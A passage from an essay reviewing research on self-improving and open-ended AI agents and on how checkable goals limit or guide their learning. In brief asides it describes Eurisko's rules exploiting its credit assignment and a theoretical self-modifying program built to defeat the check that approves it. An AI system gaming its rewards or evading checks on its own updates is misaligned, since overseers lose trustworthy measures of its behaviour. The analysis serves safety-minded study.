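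But the two conditions don't work well together if even one task had no solution before, because the right-hand side of the inequality is then infinite. Any concept that makes every task solvable satisfies the inequality, however long its description, so it no longer has to save enough to offset that length. Applying the inequality only to tasks the agent could already solve would fix this.

With that correction, a program could run the test on any given list of tasks. Cao and Yang describe an existing system, DreamCoder, that does something similar. It solves programming tasks, turns recurring pieces of code into reusable functions, and uses them to solve later tasks. But someone has to supply $F$, and if a concept's main value lies in tasks that nobody can state without it, those tasks won't be on the list.

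### Steps that lead away from the goal

A related problem arises even when the final goal is easy to check. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved controllers for simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. When they rewarded robots for getting closer to the exit, the robots tended to end up in dead ends near it, because the real route first led away. Their alternative, novelty search, ignored the exit and rewarded a robot for ending up somewhere other robots had not. If $x$ is a robot's final position and $\mu_1,\ldots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest positions that other robots have reached, the reward is

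$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{distance}(x,\mu_i).$$

On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found the exit in almost every run, whereas rewarding closeness almost always failed.

A program measured the robot's position in both methods, so this result isn't evidence against checkable goals, though people sometimes take it that way. One method failed because it used distance from a single goal as a guide. An autotelic agent that set itself goals of reaching points all over the maze would also practise the useful steps that lead away from the exit, and each of those goals would have an exact check.

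Novelty search is harder to apply outside a maze, because someone has to decide which differences count. Measuring novelty by position was a good choice in the maze, but in a kitchen it would reward the trivial rearrangements of cutlery that OMNI was designed to avoid.

Another way to preserve useful steps is to keep versions that score badly. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both agents. The underlying language model never changes. The system scores new versions and keeps them in an archive. When choosing which to modify next, it favours versions with high scores and those with few working descendants, so a weak version can still be chosen.

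The researchers compared this with a system that had no archive, in which each new version replaced the last. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The median score on test papers was 0.710 with the archive and 0.0 without it. On another task, designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot, the score was 0.372 with the archive and 0.116 without it.

A check can therefore guide the search without discarding every candidate that scores poorly. However, the system without an archive also couldn't return to an earlier version after a bad change, and the Breakout experiments showed that this alone can matter a lot. A fairer test of whether weak candidates are useful would compare the archive with a system that kept only its best version.

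### Adding checks as the agent learns

The limits of any fixed set of checks matter much less if the set can grow. Wei pointed out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that work done in advance can make a task easier to check, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics competition or a good set of tests for a programming exercise. OMNI-EPIC's language model wrote a new check for every environment, though nothing tested whether the check matched the task.

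Cao and Yang argue that an agent can't usefully expand its concepts without also expanding its ways of testing them. Lean is a partial exception, but it can't determine whether a new definition was worth making, which is the judgement they mean.

Letting an agent revise this judgement is risky. Eurisko, an early discovery program, could change its own rules of thumb, including those that determined what was worth pursuing. According to Cao and Yang, some rules exploited the way the program assigned credit. They also describe PowerPlay, a safer design in which the agent looks for the simplest task it can't yet solve, together with a change that solves it without losing any earlier skill. The agent keeps inventing tasks, but people set the rule for accepting them. Cao and Yang think no current general system can both invent lasting concepts and revise the standards it uses to judge them.

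*The Self-Improvement Problem* might seem to prove that checks can never keep up with an agent. Its impossibility theorem concerns a check that approves or rejects new versions of an agent, and it makes four assumptions:

- A new version can be any program, including one that runs the check on itself.
- Its true score depends on what it eventually does, with no time limit.
- The check always finishes and gives a verdict.
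- The guarantee has to hold for every possible new version.

Under these assumptions, no check can be both sound and complete, because a new version can do the opposite of what the verdict implies.

Even a search that only has to find some improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one will fail on some lists. Suppose every proposal but one is a copy of the current agent. The remaining program runs the search, then performs badly if the search chose it and well if it didn't. The search therefore either chooses a bad program or, by choosing a copy or nothing, misses a real improvement.

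Adding randomness to the check doesn't solve the problem either, even if the check is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time on each program. Hiding the check makes it harder for a proposer to construct a program that defeats it, but one still exists. A check that changes over time has the same weakness at every stage. Adding checks can therefore widen the range of goals an agent can safely pursue, but will never produce a perfect automatic check for all programs. The theorem doesn't cover checks that consult a person.

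The guarantee holds again if the search considers only a fixed number of proposals, allows a fixed time to generate each one, and runs each for a fixed time. It can then try them all and pick one that improves the score within the time limit. The self-referential trick no longer works, because a program that ran the whole search inside itself would run out of time and score nothing.

However, the guarantee covers only the time-limited score, which can rise while the true score falls. For example, an agent might solve ten tasks correctly but take too long on all of them, so its measured score is 0. Each update then makes it fast enough on one task to count, but unable to solve another. After five updates, its measured score has risen to 5, while its true score has fallen from 10 to 5. A sound and complete check of the time-limited score would approve every update. *The Self-Improvement Problem*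 recommends occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

This is a useful warning for designers, but it doesn't show that checkable learning must end. A check that accepts only updates with a valid proof of improvement is sound, and although it misses infinitely many real improvements, it could still accept infinitely many others. Learning would end only if the accepted improvements ran out or stopped being interesting, and the theorem doesn't show that either would happen.

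### Do skills carry over?

An agent whose filter admits only checkable tasks won't train on other tasks, but it may still get better at them. How much the filter limits what the agent learns depends on how well skills carry over from checkable tasks to the rest.

Wei's "verifier's law" is that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify. The tasks best suited to training have an objective answer and a check that is fast, can run on many solutions at once, closely tracks quality, and can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei therefore predicts a "jagged edge", with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others.

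The law fits much of the evidence, but Wei's support for it is weaker than it looks. Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that benchmarks lacking most of the properties that make a task easy to verify would struggle to become popular. If so, there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. The law also covers only how easily a model learns a task from direct training, not how much practice on one task helps with another.

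The evidence is mixed. Practicing on programs made Absolute Zero much better at mathematics, but practicing mathematics with SpyRL made the model slightly worse at writing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* suggests that the kind of feedback matters. Checks on final answers are easy to run, but the improvements they produce transfer poorly, while a better procedure or a corrected skill can help with many later problems.

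*Hyperagents* directly tests whether better procedures carry over. After the system had practised on paper review and robot rewards, Zhang and colleagues transferred its task agent, its meta agent, both or neither to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They then allowed 50 rounds of changes to the task agent but kept the meta agent fixed. The table shows the median gain in grading accuracy over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

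| What the researchers transferred | Gain in accuracy | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The ability to review papers or design rewards helped little in most runs, although the wide interval suggests it helped much more in some. The ability to improve a program carried over well. The meta agent had developed tools for tracking scores across versions and recording what had worked and why.

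The untrained agent scored 0.0 because its answers weren't in the required format, so some of the gain may come from better formatting. The advantage also shrank as the whole system kept improving. After 200 rounds, the system reached 0.640 with the transferred agent and 0.610 from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The experiment also doesn't show that skills carry over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. Paper review has no objective right answer, so the system was already learning from recorded human decisions before the transfer. The new task also came with expert grades, and the system used scores based on them when choosing its best version. The system mainly transferred its skill at using scores. An agent with this skill could make better use of a check that is weak or hard to get, such as a few guests' opinions of a meal, but it would still need some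 opinions.

### Dropping the checks

If checks prevented open-ended learning, removing them should help. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* describes an agent with no task filter and no outside check on its success. It was built on Qwen3-4B, a small model whose weights stayed fixed. The agent could read and write files and keep notes between runs, and its instructions encouraged it to be curious and explore.

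When the agent chose its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a prime number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker, and several programs for recognising perfect and square numbers. The researchers note that these are common tasks in the data used to train language models. Nearly all of them would also be easy to test with a few lines of code, even though the agent was free to choose tasks that are hard to check.

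The agent also sometimes proposed the same task again in the next run because it hadn't recorded doing it, or had recorded the result without the task. The tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to store each task together with its actions and the outcome. When a person asked for something more novel, the agent adjusted its next task but didn't save the advice, so the effect soon disappeared.

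The researchers used a small model and described what they observed, but didn't measure how often tasks repeated. A stronger model with a better memory would probably do better. Still, the experiment shows that removing a filter doesn't give an agent a reason to look for something new.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible explanation. It argues that current agents mostly answer the questions they are given rather than coming up with good ones. They explore by producing varied outputs, without predicting which action would teach them most. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a new material generates many hypotheses and tests them in any order. A curious agent would predict the result of each possible experiment under the competing hypotheses, run the most informative one, and use the result to choose the next.

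Amayuelas and colleagues propose a framework but don't test it, and they acknowledge that models may be able to do some of this within their context. Their proposal also relies on a grounded signal. The world's response shows whether the agent's predictions have improved, even if its larger goal has no check. A kitchen agent could predict which dishes a guest would finish, serve them, and learn from its mistakes without anyone defining a good meal.

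This still doesn't solve the problem of value that nobody can yet express. As Cao and Yang point out, such an agent would measure progress by how well it predicts the kind of experience it has now. It might therefore drop a concept that would matter only after its questions changed.

### Choosing what to work on

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* divides the choice of research topics into two parts, one of which is judging a proposed direction. Researchers can at least partly check these judgments. The survey cites SoundnessBench, which contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to a machine-learning conference, along with reviewers' ratings of their soundness. Twelve leading models were generally too optimistic about the proposals.

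The other part is deciding which questions to consider and noticing when one is no longer worth answering. The survey argues that checking answers can't do this, because every such check takes the question as given. An agent could have accurate feedback, varied tasks and stable training and still pursue a goal that no longer matters. The survey calls this "frame lock-in" and says that detecting it requires a viewpoint outside the agent's own criteria.

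The idea is plausible, but by the survey's own account the evidence is scattered, and some of it doesn't quite fit. In one example, agents reached the right answer in a physics simulation but defended an explanation that their own data contradicted. A stricter check on the explanation could have caught this without changing the question.

Choosing questions may also be easier to check than the survey suggests, if the check can come later. Suppose researchers gave an agent everything a field had published up to a certain year and asked it to propose questions. They could then reward the questions whose answers proved useful in later work. This would make part of the choice checkable in the slow but clear way that Cao and Yang describe. However, the agent would learn to choose roughly as the field had chosen, and it would get no reward for a good question that everyone had overlooked.
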